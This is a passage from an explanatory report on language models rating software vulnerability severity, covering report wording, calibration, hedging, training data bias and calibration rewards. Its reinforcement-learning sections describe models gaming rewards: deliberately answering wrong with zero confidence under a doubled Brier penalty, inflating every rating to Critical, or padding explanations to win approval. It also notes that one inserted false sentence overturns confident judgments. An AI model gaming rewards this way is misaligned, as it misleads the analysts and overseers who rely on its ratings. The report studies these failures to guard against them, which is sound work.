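Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models often confuse "none" with "low" here. Following the NVD's advice to assume the worst gives a score of 9.8, which is legitimate as long as the reader knows it depends on an assumption.

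Now suppose an invented company runs the software on a file server that faces the internet, and 3,000 customers have accounts on it. The vendor published the advisory and a patch yesterday. Installing the patch will take the server offline for two hours. An alarmist report might read:

> CRITICAL (9.8). Attackers anywhere in the world can seize our file server and steal every customer's data. Shut the server down now.

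A falsely reassuring one might read:

> The attacker probably needs an account, and nobody is exploiting this flaw. The server is behind our firewall. The patch can wait for next month's update.

A well-stated one might read:

> This flaw could let an attacker run commands on our customer file server, which faces the internet. We don't yet know whether the attacker needs an account. The score is 9.8 if no account is needed, 8.8 if a customer account is enough, and 7.2 if the attack needs an administrator account. CISA's catalog of exploited flaws didn't list it at 9 a.m., but the flaw became public only yesterday. We recommend installing the patch tonight, or during Saturday's maintenance if the vendor confirms by 6 p.m. that the attack needs an administrator account.

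The alarmist version presents the worst case as fact. Attackers "anywhere in the world" can use the flaw only if they don't need an account or can easily get one. The alarmist version also treats the theft of every customer's data as certain when it is only possible, and it calls for a shutdown without mentioning that a patch exists.

Each sentence in the reassuring version has a different fault. Nothing in the advisory supports "probably". The missing catalog entry means only that CISA hasn't confirmed an attack, which one day after publication is weak evidence that none has happened. The firewall has to let customers reach the server, so it may also let in an attack by the same route. Even if an attacker needs an account, 3,000 people have one, and a single stolen password would be enough.

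The well-stated version recommends almost the same urgency as the alarmist one, but it lets the reader see what would change the advice. The company should do the same thing whether the score is 9.8 or 8.8, even though those scores fall in different tiers. A score of 7.2 is in the same tier as 8.8 but would move the patch to Saturday. The company therefore only needs to ask the vendor whether the attack requires an administrator account.

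### How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

A model's internal confidence indicates to some extent which of its judgments are doubtful. This could make it easier to write a clear report, but the model's explanations don't convey it well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The study compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

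Researchers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking which had the higher confidence. The right answer did 75 to 78 percent of the time when they used the models' internal confidence, but only 59 or 60 percent of the time when they used the confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. Guessing would give 50 percent. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers.

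The gap narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. But the participants didn't answer the exam questions any better, because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. An executive who learns that a rating is doubtful has much the same problem, unless the report also names someone who can resolve the doubt.

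Most users can't see a model's internal probabilities, so they ask the model how sure it is. The answer can be far too confident. In *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), models read reports about hacking campaigns and listed the attackers, vulnerabilities and attack techniques. The two main models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, stated an average confidence of 80 to 90 percent or more, but only 5 to 32 percent of the items they listed matched the answer key. GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, was similarly overconfident. An earlier audit, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi et al., 2025), also found models overconfident on this kind of task.

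The scoring was strict because the answer key listed only the main items in each campaign. Qian estimates that about 20 percent of the models' items were relevant but missing from the key. Even if those counted as correct, the models' accuracy would still be far below their stated confidence. Most of the other errors were names that the report mentioned only as background, and the models rarely invented names.

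Repeating the task gave a better measure of confidence. Qian ran each extraction five more times and counted how often each item came back. For vulnerability identifiers, the expected calibration error was 84 to 94 points using stated confidence, but 16 to 21 points using this count. Keeping only the most consistent 30 percent of items raised accuracy by 12 to 23 points. The results were still far from reliable, with accuracy on DeepSeek's lists of attackers rising from 32 to 50 percent.

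High confidence was also easy to overturn. When Qian added one sentence to a report that falsely attributed something to the wrong party, the models changed at least 43 of 45 high-confidence judgments. Even when the added sentence was marked as unrelated background, a model tied a fake vulnerability to the campaign in up to 12 of the 45 cases. Qian concludes that confidence may determine which judgments to review first, but never which are true.

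A model's stated confidence may be less misleading for CVSS judgments than for finding every relevant name in a long report, because choosing among a few options is easier. Direct evidence is scarce. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) is, by its own account, the first study to compare models' confidence in the code they write with whether that code is vulnerable.

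Even well-calibrated confidence may not help a decision maker choose which ratings to check. A model that attached "70 percent" to each of 100 ratings and got 70 right would be perfectly calibrated, but the identical scores would give no reason to check one rating before another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated system that is wrong 25 percent of the time. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the system would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. A team aiming for 5 percent with 1,000 ratings and the same error pattern would send analysts more than 375 correct ratings along with most of the wrong ones.

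Asking a model how likely a specific mistake is, instead of how confident it is overall, can help. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for detecting attacks on websites. It asks a model for the probability that a rule detects something merely associated with the vulnerability and not the vulnerability itself. In a small check, the model's reasoning matched a human reviewer's for six of nine rules. For a severity rating, a team could similarly ask how likely it is that an attacker needs no account.

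Ma and colleagues ask the model to give a confidence for each of its four judgments about ease of attack and to cite the numbered sentences that support its answer. They instruct it to lower its confidence when evidence is incomplete and not to invent an attack scenario. If the system's filter finds no relevant sentences in a report, the system returns "empty evidence" instead of a vector, which happened with 6 of the 851 test reports. The cited sentences are probably more useful than the confidence figure because an analyst can check them in seconds.

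*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence, particularly when a prompt gives the model an "expert" role. Many security prompts assign such a role, including the one Jafarikhah and colleagues used. A team that wants a usable confidence figure should test its prompt with and without the role.

### How readers respond to hedging

Hedging makes people more careful, but not necessarily where care is needed. In 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). Most participants saw answers they believed came from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…").

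| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI's answers and raised their accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether that answer was wrong. Accuracy probably rose because participants were more cautious in general. Participants who had no AI answers did at least as well, mostly by searching the web themselves.

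A hedge such as "I'm not sure about this score" on every vulnerability report might have a similar effect at first, but a security team can't investigate every rating from scratch, and the hedge doesn't show an analyst where to start. If the report instead identifies the missing information, as in "The advisory omits whether the attacker needs an account," it is one line longer and the analyst knows what to look for.

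People are more likely to follow a model's advice when it is worded confidently. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues had non-experts identify phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a model. In the phishing task, definite wording such as "This is a phishing email" multiplied the odds that people followed the advice by about 4.8 (e^1.57, where 1.57 is the regression coefficient). Across both tasks, participants abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 8 cases and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14. Cautious wording may therefore stop people from following some wrong advice but also lead them to reject some correct advice. The study had only 58 participants and used Llama 2 and GPT-4, both long out of date, though people's response to a confident tone has probably changed less than the models have.

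### Words, percentages and ranges

People can agree on a phrase for how likely something is and still mean different probabilities by it. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. His colleagues had all accepted the phrase, but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

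Small differences in wording also affect how people treat an AI system's answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
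| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be.

Intelligence agencies try to make their words for probability clear by defining them on a scale. The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

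| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
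| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The US and UK governments' scales for probability words agree on most points, but a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. A report that uses either set of words should therefore include the scale or put the number beside the word.

A language model that chooses its own hedges has no fixed scale linking phrases to probabilities. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used a phrase such as "I think" at about the same level of confidence each time. They asked each question in 11 sets repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a statement by how rarely its other answers contradicted that statement. For GPT-5, the confidence associated with a phrase on one set of questions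 differed by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier (8 and 12 points), but its ranking of phrases by confidence changed considerably between sets. Having code choose the word from a measured probability is safer than leaving the choice to the model.

The British guidance recommends words over numbers because a figure such as 55 percent implies a precision that most intelligence judgments lack. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, goes further, calling the official US scale restrictive and cumbersome because a decision maker often needs to know only that something is likely.

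That argument is weaker for software flaws, because nearly all the relevant probabilities are near the bottom of the scale. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of published flaws. A 1 percent chance and a 4 percent chance are both "remote", but perhaps only the second justifies an emergency patch. For the payment server with its 5 percent threshold, the team should patch tonight even when an attack is "very unlikely". An executive who saw only those two words would probably wait. Reports should therefore give the chance of exploitation as a number.

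The number also needs a time period. EPSS covers the next 30 days, while the UK's national risk register assesses malicious risks, including cyberattacks, over two years, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. If a flaw had a constant 2 percent chance of exploitation in each 30-day period, its chance over 24 periods, or about two years, would be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38 percent. On the US scale, the same flaw would be "remote" over a month and "unlikely" over two years.

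A range shows how imprecise an estimate is, and it is often precise enough for a decision. If the threshold is 1 percent and the estimate is 2 to 5 percent, the team should act because the whole range is above the threshold. But a range is the wrong way to report the missing fact about privileges. "Between 7.2 and 9.8" suggests that the score could be 8.3, when only three scores are possible and the vendor could identify the right one by answering one question.

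Both governments also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. US analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a sentence like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the analysis and how quickly the situation is changing. They also state what causes the remaining doubt, which is important because a label alone explains little. Research from the National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence labels without explaining them.

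A report on a new flaw might read: "We estimate a 3 percent chance that attackers will exploit this flaw within 30 days. We have low confidence in this estimate because the flaw became public yesterday."

### Should the model recommend an action?

Some people think the model should report the evidence and leave the decision entirely to a person. The right action depends on consequences that the model usually doesn't know, such as what two hours offline would mean for a hospital. Models can also err toward too much urgency, as they did in tests by Al Haddad and colleagues. Because people tend to follow confident advice, a wrong "patch now" could do more damage than a wrong score. In a related rule for intelligence agencies, ODNI forbids analysts to shape their assessments to promote a policy.

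Others point out that evidence alone may not help a reader who can't interpret it. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues became better at recognizing doubtful answers but no better at answering. The model may also still influence the decision without making a recommendation. If company policy is to patch every Critical vulnerability within three days, a score of 9.8 already triggers that deadline. An explicit recommendation at least lets a reader see and challenge the reasoning. This view also has support in ODNI's standards, under which analysts should address opportunities for action and not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong.

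The two sides disagree less if the organization has already written down its costs and rules. Code can then derive the action, as it does with an SSVC tree, and the model doesn't have to guess what an outage would cost. Without a written policy, the model has to make up those values, which makes the case for withholding a recommendation much stronger. The report can still set out the options and what each depends on. Either way, a named person should approve any action that interrupts a service.

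### A report format

The format below puts the main point first, as ODNI's standards require. The entries are for the invented file server.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An attacker could run commands on the customer file server. The score is 9.8 if the attack needs no account, which is an assumption. |
| Evidence | The vendor published an advisory and a patch yesterday. The inventory shows the affected version on one internet-facing server. At 9 a.m. the KEV catalog had no entry for the flaw. EPSS gives an 8 percent chance that anyone, anywhere, will exploit it within 30 days. |
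| What is unknown | Whether the attack needs an account, and of what kind. Whether attackers have working code. |
| What would change the rating | If the attack needs a customer account, the score is 8.8 and the action stays the same. If it needs an administrator account, the score is 7.2 and the patch can wait until Saturday. Reports of attacks would leave the score unchanged but justify taking the server offline at once. |
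| Recommended action | Install the patch tonight. The outage would cost about $4,000 and a break-in about $400,000, so patching is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in before Saturday is above 1 percent. The team estimates 2 to 5 percent. |
| Deadline | The head of infrastructure decides by 6 p.m., and the team finishes the patch by midnight. |

The finding labels its assumption because a reader can't otherwise tell the assumption from a fact in the advisory. Under the common standards of PHIA, the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, analysts should likewise separate judgments based on information from those based only on assumptions. The evidence includes the time of the catalog check because the result could change within hours.

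A model can draft the first four parts if it quotes the text behind each judgment, while code calculates the scores and the 1 percent threshold. The estimate of 2 to 5 percent should come from someone who knows the server. EPSS can't supply it, because EPSS estimates the chance of an attack on anyone, not on this company in particular.

If the vendor replies at 4 p.m. that the attack needs an administrator account, the team should resend the report with the change and the reason at the top: "Score lowered from 9.8 to 7.2, and patch moved to Saturday, because the vendor confirmed that the attack needs an administrator account." Without the reason, a reader might think the team had made a mistake or given in to pressure.

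A report to an executive can fit in three sentences: "We recommend taking the customer file server offline for two hours tonight to fix a serious flaw. This will cost about $4,000, and waiting until Saturday carries a 2 to 5 percent chance of a $400,000 break-in. We will postpone the work if the vendor confirms by 6 p.m. that only an administrator could carry out the attack." The board needs only the quarter's totals: "The team fixed 38 of 41 urgent flaws on time. Later evidence showed that nine of the 41 had not been urgent."

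## Training a model to give accurate and calibrated ratings

Most of the models described so far were used without further training, so testers could change only the prompt. Training can make a model's ratings more accurate and its stated probabilities better calibrated, but the model also learns any errors and preferences in the ratings or rewards used to train it.

### Fine-tuning on past ratings

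Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the recorded answer to each training example more probable. In October 2026, Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, on 40,436 examples. Each example paired the description of a flaw from 2022 or 2023 with the NVD's eight judgments, weakness type, score and tier, in that order. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which here came to 0.33 percent of the model.

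For comparison, they trained a classifier that uses only how often words and word pairs occur in a description. Both systems then rated 36,325 flaws from 2024, and code calculated the scores from their vectors.

| Result on the 2024 flaws | Word-frequency classifier | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity tier | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Exact vector | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Mean absolute error in score | 0.94 | 0.85 |
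| Critical flaws recognized | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| High flaws recognized | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| Medium flaws recognized | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Low flaws recognized | 6.2% | 11.4% |

The language model did better on every line, but the gain was small for the extra computing time. All the word-frequency experiments took nine minutes, while the language model took 2.5 hours to train and another 4.9 hours to rate the test flaws. At least one of the two systems chose the right tier for 75.8 percent of flaws, so a good way of choosing between them could add several points of accuracy, but Dixit and colleagues didn't test one.

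The improvement from training was much larger when measured against the same model before training. On a random sample of 2,000 of the flaws, the untrained model got the exact vector right 2.4 percent of the time, and the trained model did so 48.0 percent of the time. The trained model's written score matched its vector 99.8 percent of the time, up from 3.4 percent before training, probably because it had learned to write the vector first and then the score that usually goes with it.

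The untrained model's severity labels also contradicted the vectors in the same answers. It labeled 62.4 percent of the sample "Critical", compared with 13.3 percent in the NVD, and labeled only nine of the 2,000 flaws "Medium". Yet its vectors produced Critical scores for only 3.4 percent of the flaws. A tester who read only the labels would have concluded that the model exaggerated severity, but calculating the scores would have shown that it missed most Critical flaws.

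### Why the trained model still leans toward alarm

Fine-tuning removed the contradictions, but the trained model still tended to overrate severity, with a signed error of +0.33 points. It gave 20.0 percent of the 2024 flaws a score of 9.8, compared with 10.5 percent in the NVD. It rated 7,568 flaws Critical where the NVD had 4,800, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings matched the NVD's.

Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the model associating each type of weakness with the scores it usually receives. One example is a heap overflow in the robot-programming software RoboDK, which "may crash the application" according to its description. The NVD scored the flaw 3.3, but the model scored it 7.8 because heap overflows often let an attacker do far worse. The model got all three impact judgments wrong. On Low-severity flaws, its scores were off by an average of 2.90 points.

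The way the model chooses its answers probably adds to the problem. For each judgment, it gives the answer it finds most probable, so it tends to overuse answers that are already common:

| Judgment | Commonest answer | Share in the NVD | Share in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | Low | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Attack vector | Network | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| Scope | Unchanged | 73.5% | 76.6% |
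| User interaction | None | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| Privileges required | None | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| Confidentiality | High | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Availability | High | 48.8% | 55.3% |
| Integrity | High | 41.2% | 45.9% |

The model overused the commonest answer on seven of the eight judgments, and on six of those seven the commonest answer is also the one that raises the score most. (Scope is the exception.)

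Suppose a description leaves out what privileges an attacker needs, and that in similar cases the answer is "none" 50 percent of the time, "low" 40 percent and "high" 10 percent. With the other judgments from the 9.8 example, the three possible scores are 9.8, 8.8 and 7.2:

Average true score = 0.5 × 9.8 + 0.4 × 8.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 9.14

A model that always answers "none" will be right more often than one that always gives any other answer, but it will over-rate these flaws by 0.66 points on average. A model can therefore over-rate flaws just by choosing the most likely answer each time.

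Predicting the score directly can avoid this. Ridge regression, which does so, had a signed error of only +0.08 in the same study. But it rarely gave very high or very low scores, and its mean absolute error was larger, at 0.98 points. A better solution is to report the probabilities of all three answers, but this is only useful if the probabilities are accurate.

### How a model learns its labelers' habits

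Measuring a model's signed error against the NVD can't reveal a bias that the model learned from the NVD. For example, the NVD assumes the worst about missing details. According to its *Vulnerability Metrics* page, a flaw published with no details gets 10.0. A model trained on enough of these ratings can learn to give vague descriptions severe scores, which a test against the NVD then counts as correct.

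Random mistakes in the training ratings, known as label noise, usually do less harm than a consistent convention. If analysts occasionally pick the wrong attack vector in no particular pattern, the errors partly cancel over thousands of examples. The effects of a convention don't cancel, and nothing in the training data identifies it as a convention.

*An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) found that severity ratings for the same flaw often differ by source. It compared three ratings for each of 2,455 flaws in Mozilla's software: one from the bug tracker, usually set by whoever reported the bug, one from Mozilla's security advisories, and one from the NVD. Mozilla's advisories rated 44 percent of the flaws higher than the NVD did, and the bug tracker rated 48 percent of them lower. A model that copied the advisories perfectly would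 therefore seem to overrate severity when judged against the NVD, and one that copied the bug tracker would seem to underrate it.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the same NVD descriptions with each set of ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the classifier scored 0.217 with the NVD's ratings, 0.086 with Mozilla's and 0.062 with the bug tracker's. This shows that some ratings are much harder to learn from a given text than others. It doesn't prove that the NVD's ratings were the most accurate, because Mozilla's team may have relied on facts that the descriptions omit, and each test used only about 245 flaws.

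The NVD's own ratings were also noisy. Eight of the flaws had received more than one CVE identifier, by mistake or through batch announcements. The NVD had given the duplicates different scores for five of these flaws, and had rated one of the five both Medium and Critical.

### Four ways to improve the training data

Low flaws made up less than 2 percent of the training examples used by Dixit and colleagues, so a model loses little by ignoring them. Class weighting tries to correct this by making mistakes on rare answers count for more. The researchers tried it on the word-frequency classifier, weighting each example in inverse proportion to how common its answer was:

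| Word-frequency classifier | Unweighted | Class-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Low flaws recognized | 6.2% | 19.2% |
| Critical flaws recognized | 73.3% | 57.1% |
| Correct severity tier | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Exact vector | 44.1% | 40.5% |

The percentages don't show how much the groups differ in size. The weighted classifier recognized about 90 more Low flaws and about 780 fewer Critical ones, but it also wrongly rated roughly 1,400 fewer flaws as Critical. A team with little time might accept that trade, but it's a bad one for a team worried about missing a serious flaw. The researchers didn't try the equivalent for the language model, which would be to show it Low examples more often.

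Weighting also magnifies the effect of labeling errors in rare categories. In the data that Jafarikhah and colleagues used, the most common attack vector was 63.6 times as frequent as the rarest. With full weighting, one mislabeled example of the rarest vector would affect training as much as about 64 mislabeled examples of the most common. Weighting distorts probabilities too. If a flaw has a 2 percent chance of needing physical access and otherwise works over the network, a model trained with 64-to-1 weights would learn a probability of 0.02 × 64 / (0.02 × 64 + 0.98), or 57 percent, for physical access. Users of the model have to correct for the weighting before treating its probabilities as real chances.

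Another remedy is to train on several raters' answers for each flaw. If three of five analysts chose "network" and two chose "local", the training target can be 60 percent and 40 percent, so the model learns that the case is disputed. Five independent ratings per flaw would be expensive, but many records already have two. VulnCheck gives the example of CVE-2023-21557, which NIST scored 9.1 and Microsoft 7.5, with no explanation of the difference. Labeling each training example with the rater's name would be more useful than averaging the two scores, which would give 8.3, a score neither organization proposed. With the labels, the model could learn how each organization scores flaws, and a user could ask for either one's rating.

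Neither remedy can supply facts that a vulnerability's description leaves out, and some descriptions contain only a product name and a type of weakness. When the fine-tuned model got exactly one of the eight judgments wrong, that judgment was privileges required in 38 percent of cases. The model chose the right tier for 61.7 percent of the flaws with the shortest descriptions (under about 194 characters) and for about 74 percent of those with descriptions in the longer half. The word-frequency classifier was only two points worse on the short ones, so a more capable model seems to help little when the description has almost no information.

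The model should be given the vendor's advisory, which NVD analysts also have, both in training and in use. If the recorded rating depends on a fact that is in the advisory but not in the description, and the model is given only the description, training rewards it for guessing that fact.

A model should be allowed to answer "unknown" when nobody has the relevant fact. It can't learn to do this from the NVD's ratings, because they include an answer to every question. Its trainers could change the recorded answer to "unknown" wherever a reviewer finds no support for it in the text, or they could use a reward that penalizes wrong guesses. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of this kind from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0, and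 a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the user requires. If t is 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A model that is 70 percent confident would then lose 0.5 points on average by answering (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5), so "unknown" scores better.

Different decisions need different thresholds, so *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training the model on all of them at once. The model states a probability, and ordinary code later checks whether it is high enough for the user's purpose. Averaged over the thresholds, the reward is one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty called the Brier score.

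### Rewards for honest probabilities

These methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, trains the model to answer correctly but not to give an accurate probability. A model that is 60 percent likely to be right gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it claims to be 60 percent or 100 percent sure. *SanSi* (2026) points out that if the reward depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each option, the model gets the highest reward by assigning all the probability to one option.

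The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, makes false certainty costly. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a flaw has a true 0.6 chance of being Critical. A model that states 0.6 pays (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the flaw is Critical and 0.6² = 0.36 if it isn't:

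Average cost = 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

| Stated probability of Critical | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **0.6** | **0.24** |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 |

If an event has a true chance p and the model states a probability q, the average squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Scoring rules are called proper when stating the true chance minimizes the average penalty, as it does here.

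When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because the unavoidable part of the score is zero when p is zero. Tan and colleagues found that small models did this. When they trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on question-answering and mathematics with only this reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Adding a point for a correct answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose if the weights are right. An honest model reports its true probability of being correct, p, as its confidence. If its reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, it averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so it always gains by making its answer more likely to be right. If the Brier score counts double, the average is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between zero and one half. On those questions, the model does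 better by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence, which scores zero.

Tan and colleagues tested the doubled penalty on four sets of questions. It did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but on another set accuracy fell to near zero. On questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy was 53 percent for the easy questions and 10 percent for the hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 percent under an ordinary reward. The model was therefore giving up mostly where it was least likely to succeed. It answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

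In severity rating, the hard cases are vulnerabilities with vague descriptions. A badly weighted reward could therefore teach a model to give absurd answers only in those cases, such as "physical access required" for a flaw in a website. Average accuracy might fall too little for anyone to notice, so a team that trains this way should check accuracy separately on short descriptions.

Some proper rewards penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as the theory predicted, and the ones rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident.

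### Whether better calibration carries over to new tasks

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. They used 20,000 questions that could be answered by combining two paragraphs from a longer set. They removed one of the two paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, which made those questions resemble a CVE description with a fact missing.

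On new questions of the same kind, the expected calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 for the same model trained only on correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62.1 and 63.0 percent). The model wrote a short analysis of the uncertainty in its answer before stating its confidence, but this analysis explains only part of the improvement. Without it, the error rose to 9 points, while prompting the model trained only on correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 37 to 34.

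The gains were smaller on other kinds of task. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) repeated the method on three models trained on mathematics, including the more recent Qwen3-8B. The table gives the average calibration error, in points, on tasks the models hadn't trained for.

| Study and model | Before training | Ordinary reward | With Brier score | Accuracy, ordinary → Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
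| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on text questions | 40 | 46 | 21 | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics | 45 | 49 | 25 | 52.5% → 50.9% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 50 | 20 | 47.6% → 46.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 34 | 48 | 22 | 47.2% → 51.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 44 | 53 | 28 | 40.5% → 42.1% |

In all five rows, an ordinary reward made calibration worse than before training, and adding the Brier score cut the error roughly in half. The remaining error of 20 to 28 points is still large. A model that states 90 percent confidence and is right 65 percent of the time would mislead most people who relied on it. Adding the Brier score can also lower accuracy on the task the model trained for. Llama-8B, for example, got 52.1 percent of the mathematics right with the Brier score and 59.5 percent without it.

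Lee and Lee further reduced the error on new tasks, to between 16 and 19 points, by having the model state a second confidence score during its reasoning and penalizing high scores when the answer was wrong. Damani and colleagues also found that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. This is easier to avoid with CVSS, because code can read the model's probabilities for "none", "low" and "high" and make them add up to 100 percent.

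None of these experiments used vulnerabilities, but results from Dixit and colleagues suggest that a model's calibration on them would worsen over time even if the task stayed the same. Their model matched the exact vector for 63.9 percent of held-out flaws from 2022 and 2023, but for only 48.8 percent of those from 2024. If it had learned to report its accuracy on the earlier flaws as its confidence, it would have been about 15 points overconfident on the 2024 flaws. Correcting this drift requires recent ratings, which have become scarcer since NIST narrowed its coverage.

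A team with a large set of past ratings may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right answers are on record, it is simpler to train directly on a proper scoring rule. Reinforcement learning suits cases where the trainer sees only the result of the action the model took, such as when a company investigates only the flaws its model rates High and never learns whether the other ratings were correct.

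*SanSi* compares reinforcement learning using a Brier-type reward with supervised training for a model that picks from a list of options. Over three runs, the average calibration error was 7.6 points with reinforcement learning and 9.3 with supervised training. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 71.7 and 72.0 percent. Differences this small hardly justify using reinforcement learning, the more complicated method, when the answers are already known.

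Ordinary fine-tuning already provides much of this benefit, because it penalizes the model according to the probability it gave to the recorded answer. The probabilities behind the ratings from Dixit and colleagues might therefore have been fairly well calibrated, at least for 2022 and 2023, but the study reports only the most probable answers, so their calibration remains untested.

### Rewarding approval or severe findings

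All of these methods need a recorded right answer. Companies that use models to find new flaws often don't have one, and may be tempted to reward something easier to count.

Suppose a company gives its model one point for every finding that a reviewer confirms as High or Critical, and nothing otherwise. If a flaw has a 20 percent chance of confirmation, the model gets 0.2 points on average by rating it Critical and nothing by rating it Low, so its best strategy is to rate everything Critical. If the company also deducted 4 points for each rejected finding, a Critical rating would raise the model's average score only when the chance of confirmation was above 80 percent.

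Analysts' approval is a less obvious problem as a training reward because it usually tracks accuracy to some extent. But participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them spot wrong answers. A model rewarded for approval could learn to write longer explanations instead of giving better ratings. Whether its ratings were too high or too low would depend on the reviewers, since bug hunters paid by severity might approve of high ratings and tired maintainers of low ones. It is safer to have analysts rate each flaw before they see the model's answer, and to reward the model for predicting their ratings.

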